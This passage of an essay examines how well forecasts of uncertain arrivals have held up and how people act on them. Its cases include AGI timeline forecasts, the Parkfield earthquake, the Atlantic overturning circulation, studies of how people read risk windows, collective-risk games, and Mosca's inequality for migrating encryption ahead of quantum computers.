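In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published the most detailed forecast of this kind. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, and how quickly "effective" computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) was growing. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) judges that most of her assumptions were right but that her date was about twenty years too late.

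The fault lay mostly in one input. Cotra's model, and a 2023 update of it by Tom Davidson, had effective computation growing about 3.6-fold a year, while later data put the figure at 10.7-fold. If AGI needs 10¹² times as much effective computation as AI had in 2020, then

years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth),

which gives about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. The first answer implies 2042, close to Davidson's median of 2043. When the analyst John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

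Most of the gap came from algorithms. Cotra expected them to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200% a year. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

Her window was decades wide, yet she put less than a 10% chance on AGI arriving as early as the dates that had become typical in forecasts by 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for treating inputs such as algorithmic progress as fixed numbers instead of ranges. The window was wide mostly because of uncertainty about how much computation AGI would need. A planner reading the published curve could easily have assumed that it also allowed for uncertainty about the growth rate.

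### Eighteen months of short-range forecasts

Short-range forecasts can be scored much sooner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what happened. FrontierMath, in the first row below, is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The evaluation organisation METR measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time.

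| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI time horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
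| AI solves a major open mathematics problem (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | By October 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most forecasters, so the typical forecaster missed by even more on the first two rows. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

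The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. It comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which asked about problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

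Armstrong and Sotala warned in 2012 about forecasts of this kind. They argued that people are fairly good at predicting when steady work will be finished, but that mathematicians rarely try to predict when a major problem will be solved, because nobody knows when the necessary insight will come. They thought any such forecast should have a much wider window, but they did not say that the wider window should include next year.

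Todd traces his early errors to two causes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he did not know whether that would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the scale of the tests. On a steady exponential trend, a score that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to go later from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12% in the same amount of time.

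These causes make the table weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly every row depends on the faster trend having continued, so the five misses are closer to one or two independent surprises than to five. Todd's formal forecasts included intervals, and three of the five outcomes fell inside them or were on track to. If these were 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would capture three or fewer of five outcomes about a quarter of the time, and more often when the outcomes are linked.

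Other short-range forecasts have been more accurate. For 2025, the median FrontierMath forecast in Epoch AI's survey was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers about six years later and judged the experts' forecasts "just right" overall. Experts' recent run of underestimates is therefore not a permanent pattern.

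The direction of the error also depends on what people forecast. Most forecasters expected little effect on total economic output and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. An analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Onset depends on what AI can do, so it is more like a test score than an economic statistic. The underestimates of test scores therefore matter more to a planner than how well forecasters predicted the economy.

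### One group's forecast, revised in public

The AI Futures Project has published more of its revisions than perhaps any other group. These are the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for AGI, according to the AI Futures Project's own record:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
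| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early changes were much larger than the later ones. Kokotajlo's median moved 43 years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2022, although the 2018 median is a rough reconstruction from a forecast for 2040.

Events explain little of the move to later dates in 2025. In December the group replaced the computer model behind *AI 2027*, and the new one put the full automation of coding three to five years later. In the AI Futures Project's breakdown of the five-year figure, about two years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated, partly because a bug was corrected. Another two came from slower growth in computing power and staff, and from counting the computing power that experiments need. The remaining year came from updated inputs, and only 0.6 years of it reflected slower measured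 progress than the group had expected.

Then the dates moved back. By April 2026 coding agents had improved faster than the group expected, and Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder is an AI for which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. By August the three forecasters who published windows for it agreed closely on the early edge and hardly at all on the late one, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported:

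| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Within three months, a report from METR cast doubt on these forecasts. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030.

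METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, so the event given a 4% chance may not have happened. If the true speed-up was near 1.3 times, the outcome would be much less at odds with the model.

A careful forecaster can still make a sudden revision. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance today and always updates correctly, the chance that this figure ever reaches 50% is at most 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If it reached 50% more often than that, and the event followed half the time, the event would have been more than 10% likely from the start. Lifland's August dates suggest that he then gave a superhuman AI researcher perhaps a 10–15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A sound forecaster who starts there should jump to more than 50% at most 20–30% of the time. Such a jump is uncommon, but it is not proof of bad forecasting, and the group has revised its dates in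 both directions, as one would expect of people following the evidence.

There are better reasons to think the windows left something out. A forecaster who moves a date by years after finding mistakes in a model had not allowed enough for mistakes in the model. Lifland did try to. In December 2025 he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible errors and data shortages that the model ignored, and moved the 90% date from 2062 to 2085. In August he and Halstead again counted unknown problems as a reason for later dates. But the next big surprise came on the early side, where those adjustments had made the forecast worse. (Kokotajlo had widened his December forecast in both directions.)

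In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks much of the November change was overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing faster progress inside their companies, and he asks why forecasters needed METR to confirm it. He also worries that some people have now overreacted, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If he is right on both points, the group changed its forecasts too late and then by too much. None of the August windows has closed yet, so it is too early to judge from the results whether he is right.

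### An earthquake that came eleven years late

Earthquake forecasters have an advantage over AI forecasters because the same fault can break many times. At Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault, earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about every 22 years on average. In 1985 the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast the next one for around 1988, with a 95% chance that it would come by 1993. The US Geological Survey surrounded the village with instruments, but the earthquake did not come until 28 September 2004.

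The gaps between the earlier earthquakes were about 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Bakun and Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake as one that had come early, which made the rest of the series look very regular and gave them a window of about five years on either side of 1988. Had they treated all five gaps alike and allowed for the uncertainty of such a small sample, a standard calculation would have given about a 70% chance of an earthquake by the start of 1993. It would also have given roughly a 5% chance of a wait as long as the real one, which lasted until 2004 and which their forecast had nearly ruled out.

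The forecasters were right about the place and size of the 2004 earthquake, and the instruments made it one of the best recorded in history. But it broke the fault in the opposite direction from the previous two earthquakes, and the instruments detected no clear warning beforehand. The preparations were useful despite the missed date because they could stay in place for another eleven years, whereas an evacuation timed for 1988 would have achieved nothing.

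### A current that may have no forecastable date

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm water north and helps keep north-western Europe mild. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated with 95% confidence that the circulation would collapse between 2025 and 2095 if emissions continued on their current path. Their central estimate was 2057.

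The Ditlevsens' method relies on the fact that systems nearing a tipping point generally recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, so their fluctuations grow larger and last longer. Direct measurements of the current across the Atlantic go back only to 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in. They found that fluctuations in this record had grown larger and longer-lasting, assumed that the current was moving steadily towards one particular kind of tipping point, and calculated when it would get there.

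Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024). They argued that nobody knows whether the assumed path towards tipping is right, whether those temperatures track the current well enough, or how far gaps in the old ship records distort the result. When they varied the temperature records and how they processed them, the same kind of calculation gave dates from 2050 to 8065.

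The Ditlevsens' interval accounted for random noise in the data but assumed that their model was correct. Ben-Yami and colleagues objected that this left out other sources of uncertainty, much as Hobbhahn had with Cotra's forecast. Their objection does not show that the current is safe. Treating a flawed forecast as a reason to expect nothing to happen is a mistake that Astral Codex Ten calls the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". Evidence that a collapse this century is unlikely has to come from elsewhere, such as a 2025 study by Jonathan Baker and colleagues in which the circulation weakened but did not collapse under extreme conditions in 34 climate models.

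### How wide, and wider on which side?

These errors are easiest to compare as ratios. The wait at Parkfield was about 1.7 times as long as the forecasters expected. Cotra's growth rate implied a time to AGI almost twice as long as the newer figures do. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, about five years after his forecast, but it came within three points of that score in 13 months. The researchers' estimate of the time until a major mathematics result was off by a factor of more than ten.

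Even careful forecasters with data are therefore often wrong by a factor of two, and larger errors are not rare. A reasonable 80% interval for something new might run from a third of the median wait to three times it, or 10 to 90 years for a median of 30. The example window of 10 to 70 years is about as wide on the early side and a little narrower on the late side. By contrast, Bakun and Lindh's window allowed an error of only about a quarter of the expected wait.

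The public AI predictions made before 1980 and the Parkfield forecast were too early, while most recent forecasts of AI's abilities have been too late. Adding probability to both tails is safer than moving every AI date earlier. Moving them all earlier would assume that the faster progress since 2024 will keep surprising people, but many forecasters have now included it in their estimates. The early tail needs particular attention because forecasters tend to add their doubts about a model only to the late tail.

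Adding even a little probability to the early years changes what a planner should do. If the planner doubles the chance of onset in the first ten years of the example window, from 10% to 20%, and shrinks the rest in proportion, the chance of being late rises from 30% to 38% for a 20-year project and from 60% to 64% for a 40-year one. For a five-year project, it doubles from 5% to 10%, and the loss needed to justify starting a $10 billion project now instead of next year falls from $30 billion to $15 billion.

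## Experiments on how people respond to uncertain timing

Even a well-calibrated forecast window is useful only if people understand it and act on it. Psychologists have tested whether they do both, mostly with forecasts of eruptions, earthquakes, floods and car accidents. Economists have studied whether a group will pay for a shared defence when its members do not know how long they have or how much they need.

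### Where in the window people expect the event

In 2007 and 2008, New Zealand's emergency services rehearsed for a volcanic eruption in Auckland. The scientists' bulletins gave time windows using "in" and "within" interchangeably. Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011), in *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events*, tested whether the choice of word matters. In their online survey, which 179 scientists, emergency managers and others completed, volcanologists gave a 68–88% chance of an explosive eruption either "in" or "within" the next ten years. Participants then rated the likelihood of an eruption in particular years, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (virtually certain). These were the average ratings:

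| Wording | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "within the next 10 years" | 4.71 | 4.79 | 4.85 | 4.90 | 4.89 | 4.55 |
| "in the next 10 years" | 4.60 | 4.76 | 4.92 | 5.12 | 5.12 | 4.77 |

With "in", 23 people rated year 10 as more likely than year 1, 6 rated it as less likely and 45 rated the two years the same. The shift towards the end of the window was statistically significant. With "within", the numbers were 16, 8 and 48, and the shift was not significant. Doyle and colleagues therefore suggest that "within" may reduce the problem, though they call the result preliminary. The evidence for that advice is thin, because 31% of people favoured year 10 with "in" and 22% with "within", a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small.

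Doyle and colleagues treat equal ratings for years 1 and 10 as correct, although the forecast did not say how the risk was spread over the ten years. If the risk was the same every year, a 68–88% chance over ten years is about 11–19% a year. On the survey's verbal scale, taken from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a chance of that size is "unlikely", a rating of 3. Yet about 60% of participants rated an eruption in year 1 as "likely" or higher. Many of them had probably applied the ten-year figure to each single year. That mistake is bigger than the shift towards year 10, and it makes the near future look more dangerous, while the shift makes it look less dangerous.

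*Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions* (Doyle, McClure and colleagues, 2014) found the same shift in windows shorter than a week. This time the word "within" did not prevent it, and scientists' answers did not differ significantly from other people's. Someone deciding whether to evacuate today could therefore underestimate today's risk whichever word forecasters use.

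Earthquake forecasts produce a similar pattern. McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai (2015), in *A tale of two cities*, gave 102 people in Wellington a forecast of an earthquake there within 50 years, and 98 people in Christchurch a forecast of a large aftershock. The Wellington group thought the earthquake was more likely towards the end of the window. The Christchurch group's estimates rose at first and then levelled off. Rising estimates might be defensible for a fault where strain is building up, but aftershocks become rarer with time, so the Christchurch group's estimates should have fallen.

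These misreadings may affect preparation less than they seem to. Doyle and colleagues warned in 2011 that the shift could delay action, but when McClure and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to prepare, the answers stayed constant across the window. People apparently did not plan to wait to prepare until the years they considered most dangerous. However, people do not always follow their stated intentions.

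One remedy is to mention a nearer time, or "anchor", as well as the end of the window. Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes*, surveyed people near Wellington (about 200, according to the NZ Herald). Adding a 24-hour anchor to a one-week aftershock forecast made people's estimates more even across the week. Adding a seven-day anchor to a one-year earthquake forecast did not remove the shift. The survey did not cover windows of decades, for which an anchor might have to be much more than a week away to make any difference.

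### Stating a risk over a longer period

People may also ignore a threat because they are told it is unlikely. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes an experiment in which players managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. Each policy cost $500, and each hazard had the same average loss, about $495. Only 33% of players insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm, while 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. Players seemed to disregard hazards below some level of probability, however large the loss.

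The same might explain why so few drivers then wore seat belts. By Slovic and colleagues' estimate, one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death rises to about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury to 33%:

chance of at least one injury = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.33

The researchers showed 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip figures or the lifetime figures. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear a seat belt more often, while 4 of the 41 people who saw the single-trip figures expected any change. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 78% in the lifetime group and 54% in the single-trip group. But the researchers had also told the lifetime group that seat belts were important and the single-trip group that they were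 unnecessary, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the period the figures covered.

In a later test, Slovic and Norman Schwalm made advertisements about the lifetime risk and showed them to several hundred volunteers. The volunteers' questionnaire answers looked promising, but according to *Determining Risks with Statistics*, a researcher who then watched them drive out of the car park saw no increase in seat-belt use.

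Experiments with money at stake provide better evidence that stating a risk over a longer period can change behaviour. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments in which people could accept a small certain loss, like an insurance premium, or risk a larger one. People were more willing to pay for protection when they saw the chance of loss over a longer period. The effect was just as large when they made the decision repeatedly and saw each time whether the loss had occurred, although earlier research had suggested that people start to disregard stated probabilities once they have experience of their own.

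The larger number accounted for most of the effect, but people became less sensitive to it as the period grew. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, uses the experiments to suggest how insurers could describe flood risk. For a 1% annual risk, they could state the 10% chance over ten years. A 0.1% annual risk comes to only 1% over ten years, which may still be too small to get attention, so they might state the 18% chance over 200 years.

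Stating a risk over a longer period suits floods better than arrival windows. A flood risk of 1% a year is the same as one of 26% over 30 years, and a homeowner needs protection from the first year either way. For a threat that arrives once, a longer period includes later dates. In the example window, the 90% chance of onset within 70 years sounds more serious than the 10% chance within 10, but it may also lead readers to picture the threat arriving in year 60. Chaudhry and colleagues add that people may give stated probabilities less weight if they think the real ones are changing, as they probably do with AI.

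A planner could avoid some of this difficulty by stating the chance of onset within the lead time. For defences that take 20 years to build, the example forecast would become "a 30% chance that the threat arrives before defences started today are ready". Readers would then not have to work out which part of the window matters to the decision. The flood experiments suggest that a larger figure would get more attention than a yearly chance of 1% or 2%, but they did not test this wording.

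### Nearer dates for AI

If people ignore distant threats, telling them that AI will arrive sooner should make them more concerned. Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by a particular year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The control group was given no date. All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, rated how worried they were, and gave their views on policies such as limits on automation, retraining and a universal basic income.

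UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports in its abstract that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for the policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a date were more concerned than the control group, but their policy preferences did not differ. The university's news release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says both that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" and that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry. The claim about 2060 fits the abstract better. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have been easier to believe than a date two years away.

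If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. With groups of that size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.16 standard deviations between two groups, which researchers would normally call small. The study could have missed a slight effect of the nearer dates, but a large effect is unlikely.

The experiment cannot show how people respond to an uncertain date, because each group read about a single year rather than a window. It was also about jobs, and a nearer date might matter more if the threat were to people's lives. However, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warning people directly about AI's most severe risks will not build the public movement needed to demand better policies.

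Menon and Zhang's participants read a short text once, and the study did not follow up with them. By the end of 2026, Americans have seen far more capable AI than they had in March 2024, and they may find an early date easier to believe. The result gives reason to doubt that publicising an early date will by itself win support for preparation, but it does not show that people would stay indifferent as evidence for that date accumulated.

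### How to word a window

The proposal to lead with the date by which arrival is 10% likely relies on people taking a 10% chance of disaster seriously. *AI Risk timelines* argues that humanity would do much more about a 10% chance of aliens landing this year than it is doing about AI, but concedes in a footnote that people might instead argue endlessly over whether the evidence justified the 10% figure.

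The author took the 10% date from the start of an 80% interval on a site that combines forecasts from thousands of people. One commenter did not believe the chance of AGI arriving that year was above 10%. Another put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. For that reader, a headline giving the 10% date would be decades too early, and the choice between the 10% date and the median would hardly matter.

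There seems to be no published experiment on whether the 10% date prompts more preparation than the median, and the available evidence is mixed. In the farm experiment, 49% of players insured against a 10% chance of loss, so many people did act on a threat of that probability. But that chance was not in dispute, and Menon and Zhang found that moving an AI date closer had little effect. The argument for using the 10% date as a deadline for defences depends instead on the harm from being late, so it would hold even if the public ignored that date.

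Readers of Ord's essay on broad timelines discussed whether ordinary people could understand several dates at once. One proposed giving the dates by which arrival is 25%, 50% and 75% likely, because American universities already publish applicants' test scores in a similar way. Another replied that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people he knew. Seismologists already publish several figures. After a significant earthquake, the USGS (US Geological Survey) forecasts aftershocks over the next day, week, month and year. These forecasts give readers both a near date and a far one, much like the anchors that Doyle and colleagues tested in 2020. The mixed results of that study are the closest thing to a test of the percentile proposal, and they support it more over days than over years.

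Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters cannot rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This short sentence makes clear that the date is uncertain without using percentages. Ord also thinks many audiences appreciate an admission of uncertainty. Some of the studies that Doyle and colleagues reviewed in 2011 found that admitting uncertainty increases trust in an adviser, but others found that it reduces trust or gives people an excuse to do nothing.

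The sentence's vague wording is probably its main weakness. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, so on his forecast "probably before 2040" means a chance of only a little over 50%. In one experiment that Doyle and colleagues cite, people took "likely" to mean 67% on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. "Cannot rule out" is even harder to interpret, because it could describe a chance of 15% or 0.1%.

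Official definitions of such words would not solve the problem. The IPCC defines "extremely unlikely" as less than 1%, yet only 7% of participants in the 2011 survey gave a best estimate in that range. The survey paper recommends using words and numbers together. Ord's sentence could include both, though nobody appears to have tested either version.

People can also disagree about forecasts stated in numbers. During the Auckland exercise, one bulletin gave a 25–50% chance of an eruption within 24 hours, rising to 75–90% within 48 hours. Participants said afterwards that one person would see a 50% chance as low while another would see it as high enough to require immediate action. The emergency managers would have had to decide beforehand what probability called for an evacuation, since clearer wording could not have settled that difference.

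### Paying for a shared defence

Preparing for a large threat usually requires many people or governments to contribute, and each would prefer to leave it to the others. Economists study this with games in which a group must collect enough money to avert a loss. They can make either the deadline or the amount needed uncertain, and the two kinds of uncertainty have very different effects.

Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied the deadline in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (2020). Their game works as follows:

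1. Six players each receive 40 units of money.
2. In every round, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund.
3. If the fund holds at least 120 units when the game ends, all players keep what they have left.
4. If it holds less, they have a 90% chance of losing what they have left.

Some groups knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds. For others, it lasted ten rounds on average but could end at random after any round once a minimum number had passed. Players who did not know which round would be the last gave more in the early rounds. They were also more likely to base their contributions on what the others had given, and their groups shared the total burden less evenly.

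Giving early makes sense in this game when the deadline is uncertain, because a player who waits to see what the others do may never get the chance to make up the difference. With a fixed deadline, a player can wait and do that at the end. The target is 120 units in both versions, so everyone still knows how much is enough.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg removed that knowledge in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten could discuss targets and make pledges before contributing. Each player had ten chips that cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15.

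Groups usually cooperated successfully when they knew they needed 150 chips. Suppose everyone plans to give 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive. A player who keeps the five expensive ones saves €4.75 after subtracting the lost payments, but the group then misses the target and the player loses €15. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not change the outcome much.

Cooperation collapsed when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. Above 100, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. To the player who gave it, that was worth €0.15, plus the €0.05 payment:

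value of one more chip to the giver = €15 ÷ 100 + €0.05 = €0.20

Giving an expensive chip cost a player €1, so each player did better by keeping it. But it was worth €2 to the ten players together, and they would all have been better off if everyone had given everything. If they all gave only their cheap chips, the group had 100 chips and was almost certain to suffer the loss.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups often succeeded when it was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide, with a sharp change in between. With the payoffs above, the change should come when the range is about 16 chips wide, because an extra chip is then worth about €1 to the person who gives it (€15 ÷ 16 + €0.05). Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore do very little to help groups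 succeed.

An uncertain deadline makes late contributions risky, while an uncertain target makes any single contribution unlikely to decide the outcome. The two sets of games also differ in group size, payoffs and the number of chances to contribute, so they are not a controlled comparison.

Preparing for advanced AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. The amount of work needed is much less certain than in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, where the largest possible target was only twice the smallest. Cotton-Barratt thought nobody knew how hard it would be to make AI safe, even to within a factor of ten. If the games are a good guide, a more precise arrival date would not remove the main obstacle to cooperation, and governments may need a way to enforce contributions.

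### From a laboratory session to decades of planning

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours and involved small sums, and many participants were students. Professionals might do better, but the eruption studies give little reason to expect it, since scientists, like other people, thought an eruption was more likely late in a short window.

Slovic and colleagues pointed out that a driver thinks about one trip, while a safety official thinks about many trips by a whole population and can be certain that seat belts will save lives. Agencies responsible for floods or road accidents have the advantage of seeing results from prevention every year. An agency preparing for a single arrival of advanced AI has no such population to observe, so its position is closer to the driver's.

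The group games leave out other features of government that could help or hinder cooperation. Players keep the money they do not contribute and take part throughout, whereas ministers spend public money and may leave office long before the threat arrives, which probably makes delay more tempting. But governments can pass laws and sign treaties that bind their successors, while Barrett and Dannenberg's players could break their pledges.

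Long quiet periods are especially hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Slovic and colleagues argued that every safe trip rewards a driver for leaving the seat belt off. A finance ministry that cuts a preparedness budget gets a similar reward each year the threat does not arrive, and the example forecast gives a 50% chance of 30 such years. Chaudhry and colleagues found that people kept paying for protection through repeated decisions, but their participants did not have to keep a programme going through several changes of government. But institutions can sometimes sustain a long effort, as the years of earthquake monitoring at Parkfield showed.

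## Quantum computers and encryption: planning against an uncertain date

Governments and companies are now replacing much of the world's encryption because a quantum computer could one day break it, though nobody has built one that can or can say when one will arrive. Their work shows how planners turn an arrival window into budgets and deadlines.

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. Related methods let a computer sign a message or a software update so that others can check where it came from. The most common systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. To break RSA, an attacker must split a very large number into its prime factors. An ordinary computer might take billions of years, according to Physics World, but a large enough quantum computer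 could finish in minutes using an algorithm Peter Shor devised in 1994.

Anyone who can intercept encrypted messages can store them now and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. If a message has to stay secret for 20 years, the damage may therefore begin on the day someone copies it. Digital signatures are less exposed because a forger needs a working quantum computer, so replacing a signature system the day before one arrives would be soon enough.

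### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) that systems protecting long-term secrets have to change earlier than others. The rule named after him adds the secrecy period to the lead time. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, give it in this form:

years the data must stay secret + years migration takes > years until the machine arrives

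If the left side is larger, the organisation will be too late to protect some of its data.

Suppose a hospital needs 8 years to replace its encryption and must keep each record secret for 10 years. It sends the last record under the old encryption in year 8, and that record must stay secret until year 18. If the machine arrives in year 15, an eavesdropper can read the records sent between years 5 and 8 while they should still be secret. To avoid this, the hospital would have had to start three years ago (8 + 10 − 15 = 3). If records had to stay secret for 20 years, even those sent today would become readable five years too soon, and an overnight migration could protect only records not yet sent.

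When the date is uncertain, the planner instead needs the probability that the machine arrives within the sum of the two periods. Experts in the latest large survey, described below, on average gave a 28–49% chance of arrival within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. For an organisation that needs five years to migrate, the 10-year estimate is the chance of being too late for some data that must stay secret for five years, and the 15-year estimate is the chance for data that must stay secret for ten.

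Migrating faster reduces the number of messages exposed, even when it is already too late to protect them all. The inequality doesn't show this because it gives only a yes or no, which can make a late start look pointless. For the organisation with a five-year migration and ten-year secrets, we can estimate the exposure by joining the survey's two points with a straight line and assuming that an eavesdropper copies everything. On average, about two to three years' worth of the messages the organisation sends during the migration would become readable too soon. Finishing in three years instead of five would cut that to between 1.0 and 1.7 years' worth.

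### What the experts expect

The survey has run every year since 2019. It asks specialists how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 in 24 hours. RSA-2048 is RSA with 2,048-bit keys. The specialists choose from ranges such as 5–30% or 30–70%, so each average has a lower value, calculated from the bottom of every range, and an upper value, calculated from the top. The latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, also by Mosca and Piani, came out in March 2026.

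| Years ahead | 2024 edition (32 experts) | 2025 edition (26 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 5–14% | – |
| 10 | 19–34% | 28–49% |
| 15 | 39% or more | 51–70% |
| 20 | 60% or more | 24 of 26 gave about even odds or better |
| 30 | about 75% or more | – |

(The 5% and 75% come from adding up the individual answers in the 2024 edition.)

*Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* gives an upper reading of 31% for ten years ahead, up from 27% in 2022. That reading later rose to 34% and then 49%. Some of the rise would have happened without any news, because the ten-year window ends a year later in each edition. The estimates for any given calendar year were roughly consistent when Mosca and Piani compared the first six editions, whereas AI forecasts have been much less stable.

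The latest rise is larger than we would expect from the passage of time alone. In the 2024 edition, the lower reading rose by about 4 percentage points a year between the 10-year and 15-year marks, so another uneventful year should have raised the ten-year figure from 19% to about 23%, but it rose to 28%. The extra five points need not mean much, since nearly all of the difference could come from three of the 26 experts moving up one step, from "about 50%" to "likely".

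The security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), in a review with the same title as the 2025 edition, lists other weaknesses. The panel has shrunk from 37 people in 2023 to 26, and none of them is based in China, though many of them see China as North America's most likely challenger. Several important technical results appeared after the survey ended but before it was published. Mosca and Piani disclose that they work for a company that sells protection against quantum attacks, and Ivezic's firm advises clients on the same problem.

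### From a window to a deadline

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *Google Just Drew a Line in the Sand* (2026) reports that NIST planned to deprecate the older algorithms by 2030 and disallow them by 2035. Mondaq explains that federal systems could keep using a deprecated algorithm while they migrated, but not a disallowed one.

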